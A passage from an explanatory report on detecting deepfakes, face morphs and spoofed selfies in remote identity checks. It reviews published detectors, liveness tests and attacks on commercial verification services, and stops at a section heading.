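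Finally, the fake may have to respond live. In Amada and colleagues' model of the attack, the fraudster generates the video in real time as the service asks for movements. The best video generators are far too slow for this. On a high-end data-centre chip, the open-source models in DF26 took between 3 and 33 minutes to make a five-second clip, about 36 to 400 times slower than real time. Face-swap tools can run live, but usually with more visible flaws. This helps the detector only while fast generators make worse fakes than slow ones, and only if the service rejects video prepared in advance.

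*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that a benchmark score measures how well a detector classifies media, and that a claim about security needs evidence that the detector prevents attacks. By that standard, a detector can be useful without catching every fake, even though an attacker needs only one success to reach his goal. If a bulk attacker currently gets one account from every ten stolen documents, adding a detector that catches half of the fakes the other checks miss would double that to 20 documents per account. The same detector gives much less protection to a single customer with a large balance, because one successful impersonation could empty the account.

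## Comparing the live face with the photograph on file

A general deepfake detector has no information about who should be in a video. In remote identity verification, the applicant supplies a portrait of the person they claim to be, so software can also compare the face in the video with that portrait. The face matcher already makes a rough comparison, but good face swaps pass it. Detectors that use the portrait are designed to measure smaller differences, or to track them through a whole video.

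### The identity that a swap loses

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Diff-ID*, argue that every face swap loses a little of the victim's identity. The shape of the eyebrows, for example, belongs partly to the person and partly to the expression, so a generator that keeps the fraudster's expression has to compromise on the victim's features. They describe the identity vectors of a genuine photograph and a swap of the same person as

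genuine = μ + ε₁

swap = μ + δ + ε₂

Here μ is the person's ideal vector, δ is the identity lost in the swap, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the effects of pose, light, age and expression. A detector has to measure δ, but the ε terms can be larger.

Even a plain comparison with a reference photograph detects face swaps fairly well. Yu and colleagues measured the distance between the identity vector of each test image and that of one genuine photograph of the same person, and got an AUC of 89.8% on Celeb-DF. The best single-image detector in their comparison, which used no reference, reached 79.4%. Swaps can therefore pass a matcher and still generally be slightly further from the portrait than genuine images are.

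Diff-ID reduces the ε terms by using a face-swapping generator to redraw both faces with the same pose, expression and background, then measures the remaining differences between the pictures. This raised the AUC on Celeb-DF only to 91.1%, so most of the benefit came from having a reference. The swaps in these tests came from older generators. Newer ones are trained to keep the victim's identity vector, so δ has probably become smaller.

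### Following the identity vector through a video

Amada and colleagues, of NEC and the University of Tokyo, designed their 2025 detector for bank checks. A face recognition network f turns the portrait and every video frame into identity vectors. The software then calculates two series of differences:

frame to reference: f(frame t) − f(portrait)

frame to frame: f(frame t + 1) − f(frame t)

The frame-to-reference differences measure how far the face is from the claimed person's, and the frame-to-frame differences measure how much the identity varies as the face moves. The frame-to-frame differences should help detect expression swaps, which may stay close to the portrait throughout.

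In a made-up example, the portrait has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), like the passport portrait in the earlier matching example. The bank receives three frames, either from the real holder or from a face swap.

| | Genuine video | Face swap |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | (0.70, 0.70, 0.10) |
| Frame 2 | (0.62, 0.78, 0.05) | (0.78, 0.55, 0.30) |
| Frame 3 | (0.61, 0.79, 0.02) | (0.66, 0.74, 0.05) |
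| Frame 1 − portrait | (−0.20, 0.20, 0.00) | (−0.10, 0.10, 0.10) |
| Frame 2 − portrait | (−0.18, 0.18, 0.05) | (−0.02, −0.05, 0.30) |
| Frame 2 − frame 1 | (0.02, −0.02, 0.05) | (0.08, −0.15, 0.20) |
| Frame 3 − frame 2 | (−0.01, 0.01, −0.03) | (−0.12, 0.19, −0.25) |

A matcher with a threshold of 0.5 would accept all six frames, because each is within a cosine distance of 0.05 of the portrait. The swap's frames are slightly closer on average, since its generator built the face from the portrait. But the differences between consecutive frames have lengths of 0.06 and 0.03 in the genuine video, and 0.26 and 0.34 in the swap.

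Three frames give three reference differences but only two frame-to-frame differences, so the software drops the reference difference for the last frame. The full detector uses 64 frames, which give 63 steps. At each step, a recurrent neural network receives both differences and updates a running summary of the sequence. Two further layers turn the final summary into a score. Training penalises wrong scores, pulls the summaries of real sequences together and pushes those of fakes away.

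The detector needs several videos of each person, so the reference can come from a different recording. FaceForensics++ doesn't have enough, so Amada and colleagues used the Korean DeepFake Detection Dataset (KoDF), which covers 403 people and includes three identity-swap methods and two expression-swap methods. They trained and tested the detector on different people. But the reference was always a video frame, never a photograph of a printed document, so the results don't show how well the detector works with a scratched card or a ten-year-old portrait.

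### Clean and blurred video

The detector and a self-blended detector, which learns from self-blended images, were both trained on KoDF. On familiar kinds of forgery from that dataset, they had about the same AUC (95.70% and 95.40%). On Celeb-DF, the detector reached only 75.87%, against 83.72% for the self-blended detector. The self-blended detector did even better when its developers trained it on FaceForensics++, so the real gap on clean video is probably wider.

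Blur reverses the detectors' ranking. The table gives AUCs on Celeb-DF at five levels of blur, calculated from the published losses. LipForensics, a third detector, checks for unnatural mouth movements.

| Detector | No blur | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amada and colleagues | 75.8 | 73.4 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 73.6 | 71.5 |
| Self-blended images | 83.7 | 76.1 | 72.7 | 66.2 | 59.3 | 54.7 |
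| LipForensics | 82.1 | 72.6 | 65.7 | 56.1 | 51.1 | 48.1 |

Blur removes the traces of blending long before it makes a face unrecognisable. The self-blended detector is still ahead of Amada and colleagues' detector at the first level of blur but falls behind at the second. At the strongest level, the self-blended detector loses 29.0 points, compared with 4.3 for Amada and colleagues' detector.

The identity comparison is more robust but still not accurate. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 75.8% corresponds to catching about 9% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 71.5% to about 6%. The self-blended detector would catch about 17% on clean video and 2% under the strongest blur. A bank could run both and give more weight to the identity comparison when the video is poor, but it would have to test that combination itself.

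### What the portrait contributed

Amada and colleagues tested their detector on KoDF with each series of differences alone and then with both. Frame-to-frame differences gave an AUC of 94.22%, frame-to-reference differences 95.28%, and the two together 95.35%. Adding the portrait raised the overall result by about one point. The gain was larger on FSGAN, an identity-swap method, where the AUC rose from 91.19% to 96.67%. The researchers did not repeat this comparison on unfamiliar datasets, where a reference might matter more.

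The choice of face recognition network made a much bigger difference. With a network trained using ArcFace, the detector's AUC on Celeb-DF was 50.75%, which is about chance. Training a network of the same design on the same photographs with a newer method, AdaFace, raised the AUC to 69.14%, and training on a larger set of photographs raised it to 75.87%. The three networks ranked in the same order at recognising people in low-quality images. A bank that uses this type of detector should therefore expect its detection results to change whenever it replaces the recognition network.

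The selection of frames also changed the scores, as the AUCs below show.

| Frames given to the detector | Celeb-DF | Google's collection | DFDC preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 consecutive, main comparison | 75.87 | 85.25 | 80.24 |
| 64 picked at random | 74.19 | 94.21 | 91.17 |
| 64 consecutive, test of sequence length | 75.87 | 92.58 | 90.59 |
| 16 consecutive | 82.69 | 89.75 | 85.82 |
| 4 consecutive | 80.54 | 90.17 | 91.00 |
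| 2 consecutive | 79.32 | 89.11 | 83.31 |

Two rows describe the same setting, 64 consecutive frames, but their results differ by 7 points on Google's collection and 10 on the DFDC preview. Separate training runs might explain this. In the main comparison, the detector scores about the same as the self-blended one on the DFDC preview (80.24% against 80.19%), but it would lead by 10 points if the other row's figure were used. Differences of a few points in this study are therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

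Two frames worked better than 64 on Celeb-DF. Amada and colleagues suspect that a detector trained on consecutive frames can overfit to the way identity vectors change in its training videos, which would also explain why random frames did better on the other two collections.

### The inner and the outer face

Most face swaps replace the area from the eyebrows to the chin and leave the fraudster's own hairline, jaw and ears. Face matchers rely mainly on the inner face, so they make little use of these outer features. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Celebrities from DeepFake with Identity Consistency Transformer*, trained a network called ICT to produce one identity vector for the inner face and another for the outer face. They trained it on real photographs in which they had swapped the inner faces of different people. A large distance between the two vectors suggests a swap.

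The reference-assisted version stores an inner-face vector and an outer-face vector for each known person. It finds the stored inner face closest to the one in the suspect image, then compares that person's outer face with the one in the image. It also looks up the outer face and compares the inner ones. The final score combines these two distances with the original one, and gives a lookup less weight when its closest match is far away.

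When Amada and colleagues ran both versions, the reference helped greatly on two collections and not at all on the third.

| Collection | ICT alone | ICT with references |
|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | 80.58 | 96.08 |
| Google's collection | 86.78 | 97.21 |
| DFDC preview | 62.94 | 62.01 |

The DFDC preview contains videos with reduced resolution, frame rate and encoding quality, which may explain the failure. But Dong and colleagues found that ICT withstood most kinds of image damage except heavy noise, so something else about the dataset may also be responsible.

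The 96.08% is also a poor guide to what a bank would get. In Dong and colleagues' tests on Celeb-DF, ICT had an AUC of 85.71% without references and 94.43% with them. Most of that gain came from looking up the outer face, which alone gave 92.52%. In a bank check, the outer face belongs to the fraudster, and the bank usually has no record of him. It has only the victim's portrait, so it can compare only the outer faces, which gave an AUC of 87.45%.

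Accuracy also depends on the number of photographs on file. Dong and colleagues stored ten images per person. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with one image, the AUC on Celeb-DF fell from 94.4% to 85.5%, no better than ICT without a reference. A new applicant usually supplies one portrait, and their hairstyle and weight may have changed since it was taken. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that ICT can miss expression swaps, where the inner and outer face belong to the same person.

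### When the service has earlier videos

A bank that kept a customer's onboarding video may have more than a portrait to compare when the customer asks to recover an account. In *MOTIF*, Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026) built a detector that checks videos of public figures against genuine videos of the same person. For each frame, it fits a three-dimensional model of the face and records 150 numbers for its shape, expression and position. A second part tracks lip movement. The detector then makes the comparison in three-second windows.

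Affatato and colleagues trained MOTIF on real interviews with thousands of people, without any fakes. Its AUC averaged 90.8% over four collections, below the 95.2% of LipForensics. Heavy video compression lowered MOTIF's AUC to 86.2% and that of LipForensics to 70.4%. Four general detectors lost 24.6 points on average, compared with 4.6 for MOTIF. This agrees with the blur tests, although the two detectors describe a face in different ways.

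The comparison worked less well on lip-synced videos, which alter only the mouth. Its AUC was 63.7% on one collection of them. A stored video also protects only the person who recorded it, so if a fraudster opened the account with a fake, the comparison would confirm the fraudster and reject the victim.

### When the photograph is a morph

All these detectors depend on the reference photograph being genuine. If it is false, a close match is no longer evidence that the person is honest. The best-studied kind of false reference is a morph, a portrait that blends the faces of two people.

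*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) describes how a wanted criminal, who would be arrested if he travelled on his own passport, could use an accomplice's instead. The accomplice, who has a clean record, applies for a passport with a photograph that blends their two faces. The authority recognises the accomplice in it and issues a genuine document. On its BioLab page *Face Morphing*, the same University of Bologna group says the 2014 work was the first to show that automatic face recognition is highly vulnerable to such images. Ferrara and Franco (2022) explain that an automated border gate compares the traveller with the digital portrait stored in the passport, so two people can share the document if both resemble that portrait.

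This works because the morph's vector is close to both people's vectors. In the earlier matching example, the bank compared a stranger's vector, (0, 0.6, 0.8), with the portrait's vector, (0.8, 0.6, 0), and rejected the stranger. A morph halfway between them has the vector (0.49, 0.73, 0.49). Its similarity to each person is 0.82, so its distance from each is 0.18, well inside the bank's limit of 0.5.

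Free and commercial programs make morphs, either by lining up facial features and blending the pictures or with a neural generator. Making one takes little expertise, according to Ngan and Grother (2025) in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance on using morph detectors. A blend of two people of the same sex, similar age and the same ethnicity is much harder for an official to notice. Nobody knows how common morphs are in real documents. The guidance cites cases in Slovenia and activists who got a photomontage into a passport in 2018. It notes that ordinary border and immigration work, not detection software, exposed the known cases.

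Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (2026) reports on a talk by Mei Ngan of NIST. She showed that over seven years, leading developers' matchers had come to make far fewer errors on ordinary photographs, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. A matcher has to accept a person whose face has changed with age, and that tolerance can also lead it to accept a morph that blends the person's face with someone else's.

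### Detecting a morph from one photograph

Single-image detectors look for traces of blending in the portrait, such as ghostly edges around the iris, nostrils and lips, or uneven skin texture. They suit a passport office that has only the submitted photograph. Like deepfake detectors, they are less accurate on images from unfamiliar programs. NIST reported in August 2025 that the best ones catch up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate if they have trained on examples from the program that made them, but the detection rate can fall well below 40% if they have not.

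Early tests showed the same pattern. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed 5% of the morphs made with the university's own technique.

Printing makes detection harder. When NIST printed and scanned a set of photographs, most detectors flagged nearly all of them as morphs, including the genuine ones. The Bologna detector instead missed many more morphs than before. Photographing a printed card with the applicant's phone degrades the image in a similar way, so a bank that does this should test a single-image detector on its own document images before relying on it.

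### Detecting a morph by comparison

Comparison-based detectors measure how far the suspect portrait differs from a trusted live image, which gives them evidence a forger can't remove. A genuine holder's live image usually resembles the portrait strongly, a stranger's hardly at all, and that of a contributor to a morph falls in between. In the vector example, the holder's selfie has a similarity of 0.96 to a genuine portrait, while each contributor has a similarity of 0.82 to the morph. Ageing, surgery and poor image quality can also lower an honest person's score, which is the main source of false alarms.

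Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026), in *Face Re-morphing*, tried to sharpen the comparison by morphing the portrait with the live image and measuring the change in similarity:

Δs = cos(live, new morph) − cos(portrait, live)

Morphing a genuine portrait with the live face changes it little, because both pictures show the same person. If the portrait is already a morph, adding the live face moves it towards the person present. With exact halfway blends, the change in the vector example is 0.03 for the genuine portrait and 0.13 for the morph.

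In that idealised case, however, Δs depends only on the original similarity, so it ranks every pair in the same order as the plain comparison. Any gain must come from differences between real software's morphs and a perfect halfway blend. The measured gain was modest. On FEI Morph, a set of laboratory portraits, the plain comparison had an equal error rate of 1.7% when the criminal was present and 15% when the accomplice was. The best re-morphing method reduced these to 1.1% and 11%, while one other method made both results worse.

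The accomplice is harder to catch because many of the test morphs contained 70% of the accomplice's face. To catch 99% of morphs, Jin and colleagues' best method would have wrongly flagged 0.25% to 5% of genuine pairs when the criminal was present, depending on the recognition network, and 76% to 86% when the accomplice was present. This matters most to passport offices, which see the accomplice, while a bank is more likely to see the criminal using the finished document. The test had only 400 genuine pairs, so 0.25% is a single pair, and all the images were digital, with no printing or scanning.

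Vision-language models, which take in images and answer questions about them, can also compare the two faces. In *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Ramachandra and Li (2026) had such a model compare document and live photographs, using whichever of 50 instructions worked best on labelled examples. With that instruction, the model missed 19.17% of morphs, compared with 70% for a handwritten one, and flagged no genuine pairs. Only about 40 of the 160 test pairs were genuine, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. All 23 missed morphs were made with the older technique of aligning and blending facial features.

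### Morph detection in practice

NIST's independent tests use morphs that developers have never seen. Its August 2025 summary put the accuracy of the best comparison-based detectors at 72% to 90%, and their results were more consistent across morphing programs than those of single-image detectors. In May 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading detector that catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photograph in 100. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the evaluation's results page, uses a stricter limit of three wrongly flagged genuine photographs in 1,000.

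The false alarms matter because morphs are probably rare. If one in 10,000 applicants uses a morph and a bank has 10,000 applicants a day, then at a 1% false-alarm rate its reviewers would see about 100 genuine customers a day and would catch the one morph on about three days out of four. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. This would show a bank how common morphs are without delaying customers.

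The guidance by Ngan and Grother focuses mainly on passport offices and border control, but parts of it apply to remote checks. It recommends a high threshold where morphs are unlikely and there are few reviewers, and a lower one where the risk is greater. In its example of remote enrolment, applicants flagged by the software finish the process in person. Many of them will be honest, so this only works if they can reach a staffed office.

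A reviewer should then look for scars, moles or differences in the ears, which can reveal a second person, and take a new, good-quality photograph. If the new photograph still matches the portrait much less closely than two photographs of the same person usually do, and the document is recent, the portrait may be a morph. The guidance also suggests searching for the portrait among earlier photographs. For a morph, this search can return two different people, both with high but somewhat reduced scores. A bank could search its own customers' photographs this way, but it would find only people in the morph who already have an account.

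NIST's preferred remedy is to keep morphs out of documents by having officials or trusted equipment take the photograph. A bank can't control how a passport office works, so it has to deal with morphs in documents already issued.

A remote check also lacks the trusted live image that these morph detectors need to test the portrait. Amada and colleagues instead assume the portrait is genuine and use it to test the video. In many attacks, one of the two images is authentic. A thief with a stolen passport submits a fake selfie with a real portrait, and the user of a morphed passport can submit a real selfie. Running both detectors would therefore cover more attacks than running either alone, but both can fail when the portrait and the selfie are forged to match.

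### Portraits made or altered with AI

A fraudster who forges the card can easily control both the card photo and the selfie. The Hong Kong rings that altered lost identity cards did this, and could then submit their own selfies. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity document forgery, reports an arrest and a guilty plea after the sale of more than 10,000 AI-generated documents worldwide.

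If an altered portrait blends the victim's face with the fraudster's, it resembles a morph, and a comparison-based detector may pick up the reduced similarity to the selfie. But nobody at an issuing office has to recognise the victim in a forged card's portrait, so it can look exactly like the fraudster. The card and selfie then match, as they do when both show the same fully synthetic face.

Some detectors therefore examine the document. Kumar, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents*, trained one detector on the portrait and another on the text fields, then combined their scores, because a forger usually changes only those small areas. The combined system did better than general-purpose forgery detectors and had one-thirteenth as many trainable parameters. Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *FantasyID*, made invented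 identity cards with real people's faces and altered them with generative tools. Four leading general forgery detectors had difficulty detecting the changes. Good scores on ordinary photographs are therefore weak evidence that a detector can check documents.

The portrait on an e-passport's chip is harder to forge than the printed one because it is stored under the issuing state's digital signature. A service that reads the chip can compare the selfie with that portrait, and some services can compare it with the issuer's own record. Either comparison should expose a replaced photograph, but neither exposes a morph, because the issuing authority accepted the blended portrait and stored it in both places.

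## Testing that a live person is in front of the camera

A printed photograph of the document's holder can pass the face matcher, so the liveness check has to detect it. Passive checks analyse the selfie or video that the applicant sends anyway. In active checks, the system prompts the applicant to do something, or changes the light on the applicant's face, and tests whether the video shows the right response.

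Each check relies on a physical difference between a living head and an object that imitates one.

| Check | Physical fact | Presentation attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Paper and mask materials lose fine skin detail and reflect light differently | Prints, simple masks |
| Screen patterns | A display's pixel grid interferes with the grid of the camera's sensor, which produces wavy bands | Photographs and videos shown on a screen |
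| Depth | The nose is closer to the camera than the ears | Flat prints and screens |
| Pulse | Each heartbeat changes how much light the skin absorbs | Prints and most masks |
| Requested movement | A print or an old recording can't react to an instruction | Prints, recordings made before the check |
| Coloured light from the phone's screen | Nearby skin reflects the colour that the screen shows at that moment | Old recordings, flat prints |

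### Depth and pulse

Some phones have infrared or depth sensors, but most laptops don't, so a service usually has to work out depth from an ordinary video. Suppose the phone is 30 cm from the applicant's nose and 42 cm from the ears, and the applicant moves it 3 cm closer. The nose now looks 11% larger (30 ÷ 27) and the ears only 8% larger (42 ÷ 39). In a flat photograph 30 cm from the phone, the nose and ears would both look 11% larger.

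A pulse check, or remote photoplethysmography (rPPG), measures tiny changes in skin colour. Software averages the colour of part of the face in each frame and checks for a regular rhythm of 0.7 to 4 cycles a second (42 to 240 heartbeats a minute). According to *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Facial Recognition with RGB Cameras*, photographs have no such rhythm and most masks hide it, though extremely thin ones may not. A good video replay can pass because the recording contains the colour changes.

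Some researchers have also proposed pulse checks against deepfakes, assuming that a generated face has no heartbeat. That assumption doesn't fit face swaps well, since there is a living person under the new face. *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) tested this on videos of people who wore a pulse sensor during filming. After a face swap, the frequency pattern of the pulse in the video still correlated with the sensor's at 0.702. Transferring another person's movements to the face disrupted the pulse far more.

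Deepfake detectors that seem to rely on a missing heartbeat may be measuring something else. In *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026), simple colour traces detected talking-face forgeries with an AUC of 99.8%, compared with 87% for a dedicated pulse extractor. On fully synthesized videos, the signal was just as useful when the researchers took it from the background, and most of it was at frequencies above a heartbeat's. Adding an artificial pulse had little effect on the results, but removing high-frequency content made most synthesized videos pass as real. Strong video compression might do the same. A bank can therefore use a pulse check against masks, but should not rely on it to detect deepfakes.

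### Why a check for prints and masks passes a face swap

An injected face swap involves no paper, display or mask, so it lacks the traces that most passive checks look for. If the fraudster swaps another person's face onto his own, the video also shows a real head moving naturally. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) notes that developers usually build a check against one type of presentation attack, and that it often fails even on other presentation attacks.

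In *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024), Xu, Zhao and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division measured how badly such checks fail on deepfakes. They trained three versions of the same image network, each on a different set of attacks. Each cell of the table gives the missed-attack rate, then the genuine-user rejection rate, in percent. DeeperForensics is a collection of face swaps that none of the versions had trained on.

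| Attacks in the training data | Prints and replays | FaceForensics++ deepfakes | DeeperForensics swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints and replays | 1.5 / 0.0 | 31.3 / 65.7 | 91.7 / 5.6 |
| FaceForensics++ deepfakes | 38.3 / 48.3 | 2.7 / 0.9 | 13.3 / 79.5 |
| Both | 0.6 / 2.8 | 1.9 / 0.3 | 99.8 / 0.0 |

The network trained on prints and replays missed 1.5% of them but 91.7% of the DeeperForensics swaps. A detector's miss rate has to be read together with the share of genuine users it rejects, because random guessing gives rates that add up to 100% at any threshold. For every unfamiliar attack in the table, the total is between 87% and 100%. The 13.3% miss rate in the second row is therefore not a good result, since the detector also rejected four in five genuine users.

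Training on both kinds of attack worked well on familiar material but gave no protection against the unfamiliar swaps. Later work has the same gap. *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (Balykin, Polevoda and colleagues, 2025) trained one model on matched pairs of genuine and attack selfies. The model's two error rates averaged 2.10% on a shared benchmark of physical and digital attacks. Another combined model, in *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025), was 72.36% accurate on the edited faces from Dang and colleagues' collection, a type of digital attack it had not trained on.

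A check of a single image cannot detect an attacker who injects a genuine photograph of the victim. Xu and colleagues submitted genuine images to three liveness models twice and counted the second submission as an attack. Each model gave an image the same score both times, so it accepted the same share of replays as of genuine images, between 93% and 99%. Xu and colleagues recommend single-image checks only for low-value transactions on equipment that the operator controls, such as a public kiosk.

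### Attacks on commercial services

*Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known test of commercial liveness services against deepfakes. It covered six large Chinese suppliers and used one photograph of each victim, with six published methods for face swaps and expression swaps. The researchers sent the fakes to the services as data, bypassing the camera as an injection attack does. A fake succeeded only if it passed the liveness check, the face matcher and any deepfake detector.

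The best attack method against silent video checks, in which the applicant just looks at the camera, succeeded more than 40% of the time on each of the five services that offered such a check, and more than 90% of the time on one. Prints and replays hardly ever got through the suppliers' checks.

Some of the researchers' comparisons between fake and genuine material exaggerate how weak the checks are. One supplier's photo check accepted 78% of the face-swapped images and only 68% of the genuine ones. But the researchers had built the swaps on images that the same check had already accepted, and had picked the genuine images at random from a research collection. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a fake is more likely to pass than an honest customer's selfie.

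Asking applicants to do something, such as read out random digits, helped less than expected. One supplier tested the speech and the face separately, so a video with the right audio passed even when the lips didn't move. Its speech check let through over 60% of the best fakes, more than its silent check did. Another supplier compared the lips with the digits, and no fakes passed until the researchers made videos with matching lip movements. Longer digit sequences did not improve security.

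Asking for head movements worked no better. One service that did so accepted 80% of the best method's fakes. A German supplier accepted 84% of fakes in its silent check and 82% when it also asked for movements. It had passed testing under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for evaluating liveness checks, but that standard covers attacks presented to the camera, so passing is little evidence that a service can detect injected video.

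The researchers also tested four demonstration apps and got past three. The fourth checked whether the video was continuous, and rejected fakes based on separate clips joined together. A fake based on one continuous recording lowered the app's confidence score for an attack from 0.99 to about 0.5, close to its threshold. The researchers then attacked the accounts of consenting volunteers in four public apps, including an airline's and an insurer's, and succeeded in all four. The suppliers have had years to improve their products since then, so these rates don't describe today's versions, but they show that a prompt adds little if the service checks only whether the movement took place.

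### Why a live swap can follow prompts

A random prompt works well against a video made in advance. If the service randomly picks three actions from a list of four, allowing repeats, a prepared video has a 1 in 64 chance of matching the sequence. With three attempts, the chance is still under 5%.

A real-time face swap copies the fraudster's own movements, so it doesn't have to guess which movement will be requested. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) cite attacks on mobile face-check software and Li and colleagues' results as evidence that testing for motion alone is insufficient. They argue that prompts should create situations that face-swap software handles badly, so that a deepfake detector has more flaws to find.

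Turning the head can expose a deepfake. The software has to locate points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth before it can place the new face, and some of these points disappear in a profile view. Yang and colleagues found that extreme head angles led to misplaced or incomplete forgeries. In an early experiment with live video fakes, *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) reported negligible distortion at 35 frames a second as long as the face stayed frontal. *DF-Captcha* (2022) suggested asking a suspicious caller to turn the head to an oblique angle, press on the nose or turn around.

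When someone covers part of their face with a hand, the face-swapping software has to detect the hand and leave it visible. If it doesn't, it draws the victim's cheek over the fingers.

### Testing the prompts

For *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) filmed 47 people responding to eight prompts, including turning the head, covering the face with a hand and sticking out the tongue. They then made fakes of each participant, driven by each of the others, using two face-swap methods and one that animates a portrait. The dataset contains 56,247 videos, including the genuine recordings.

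Researchers measured whether each fake still showed the requested action. With one of the three swap methods, 98.1% of fakes showed the head movement, but only 6.2% showed the hand over the face. The other two methods have identical published rates for six of the eight prompts, which may be an error, so the first method's figures are safer to use.

Prompts also helped people judge the videos. In a test with 43 people, the judges separated genuine videos from fakes with an AUC of 88.6%. For the more convincing swap method, a prompt raised the score for visible faults by 25%, but it also raised the score of genuine videos by 12%. An honest person who covers or stretches their face may therefore look more suspicious to a reviewer.

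Existing deepfake detectors did little or no better than chance on these videos. A self-blended detector had an AUC of 50.0%, and one that looks for inconsistencies over time reached 53.7%. The researchers suggest that prompts produce faults that are largely missing from the detectors' training data. Their own model, which combined a measure of image quality with a test of whether the action took place, reached 80.1%.

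Firc and colleagues got a much better result from an existing detector in 2026. Six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and 12 attacks, 108 sessions in all. The attacks used two publicly available face-swap programs that ran in real time and fed their output to the service through a virtual camera. One program needs a model trained on the victim in advance, and the other works from a few photographs. In every session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine random actions.

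The detector, which had not trained on either program's output, had an AUC of 87.8% on the still segment and 98.8% when the researchers averaged its scores over all the actions. If the scores follow bell curves, this would raise the share of fakes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from about 25% to about 81%. Some of the gain probably comes from having more video to average, since no single type of action did as well as the average. The study had no sessions in which people held still for longer, so it can't separate the effect of the actions from the effect of the extra video.

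The table gives the AUC for each type of prompt on its own.

| Prompt | Program with a trained model | Program using photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 84.7 | 91.0 |
| Change expression | 87.1 | 92.4 |
| Turn or lean the head | 92.7 | 94.3 |
| Cover part of the face | 88.2 | 84.0 |
| Two actions at once | 93.2 | 86.7 |

Covering the face made the photograph-based program's swaps harder to detect than holding still did. This is probably because the program was set to keep hands and other objects in front of the swapped face, but the researchers did not repeat the test with that feature off. This was the only one of the eight comparisons with holding still in which the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. If no prompt had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the eight would look significant by chance about a third of the time.

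Mittal and colleagues found the hand prompt the most effective of their eight and head movement the weakest. The newer study found the reverse, at least for one program. The two studies used different methods and measures, but the reversal is a good reason not to choose prompts based on an old study. A bank would have to retest its prompts against current programs, using its own detector.

### Delay

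A live swap takes time because it has to capture the fraudster's movement, generate a new face and pass the result to the app. In Firc and colleagues' sessions, genuine users took a median of 3.1 seconds to complete a prompt, while attackers took 3.6 seconds with one program and 4.0 seconds with the other. All six volunteers were slower when attacking than when appearing as themselves.

Timing alone is still a weak test. It separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 73.2%, which means catching about 7% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate if the times are normally distributed. It worked best for the prompt to cover the face (AUC of 80.0% for single actions). The detector did worst on that prompt against the photograph-based program, so the two signals could complement each other. But the times come from one fast computer, and a poor connection or an old phone would also slow an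 honest customer's response.

Measuring a reflex could make delay more informative, because people's reflexes vary by fractions of a second, while the time they take to read and follow an instruction varies by several seconds. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) proposes moving a target at random and changing the screen's brightness, then checking how the eyes follow and how the pupils react. Rendering a fake face adds to a person's normal delay. The protocol's penalty grows with the square of the deviation from that normal delay, so an extra 200 milliseconds is penalized four times as much as an extra 100. An instant response would also count against the applicant, because a living eye takes time to react.

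### Light from the screen

In an active illumination check, the phone shows a random sequence of colours and the software tests whether the face changes colour to match. An old recording has the wrong colours or none, even if it shows the real victim. Light weakens with the square of the distance, so if the phone is 30 cm from the nose and 42 cm from the ears, the ears receive about half as much light as the nose, (30 ÷ 42)² = 0.51, while a flat photograph is lit almost evenly.

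A live swap is harder to catch with coloured light, because the light falls on the fraudster's real face and swap programs often copy the colour of the surrounding skin onto the new one. Mittal and colleagues tested a related prompt, in which participants lit their faces with a flash, and the flash was still visible in 83.3% of the fakes from one swap method. Swap programs have more trouble with the finer effects of light. The World Economic Forum's researchers noted that shadows and colour could fail to follow a sudden change of light, and *Exploring Specular Reflection Inconsistency for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (2026) argues that shiny highlights on skin are especially difficult to reproduce because they depend on many physical quantities at once. Its detector compares the highlights with the skin texture and the direct light.

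Reflections in the eyes can also help test for a live person, because the cornea acts as a small curved mirror. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) displays a distinct pattern on the screen and looks for its reflection in the eyes of the person on the call. The eyes take up few pixels in a selfie video, so this method needs a good camera and little compression.

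According to Xu and colleagues, checks that send out a signal the service can verify are more secure than passive checks or requested movements. They also point out that existing colour checks do not establish that the colours in the video came from the screen. An attacker might be able to add them with software. Only tests against live face swaps that try to do this would give reliable evidence, and Xu and colleagues report none. The service needs other checks on the device to establish that a real camera recorded the light.

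*Shaking the Fake* (2024) detects fakes by vibrating the phone during the call, which blurs the video in a known pattern. The software then checks whether the face shows the expected blur. This was more accurate than six other methods on the researchers' own collection of fakes.

### Time and accessibility

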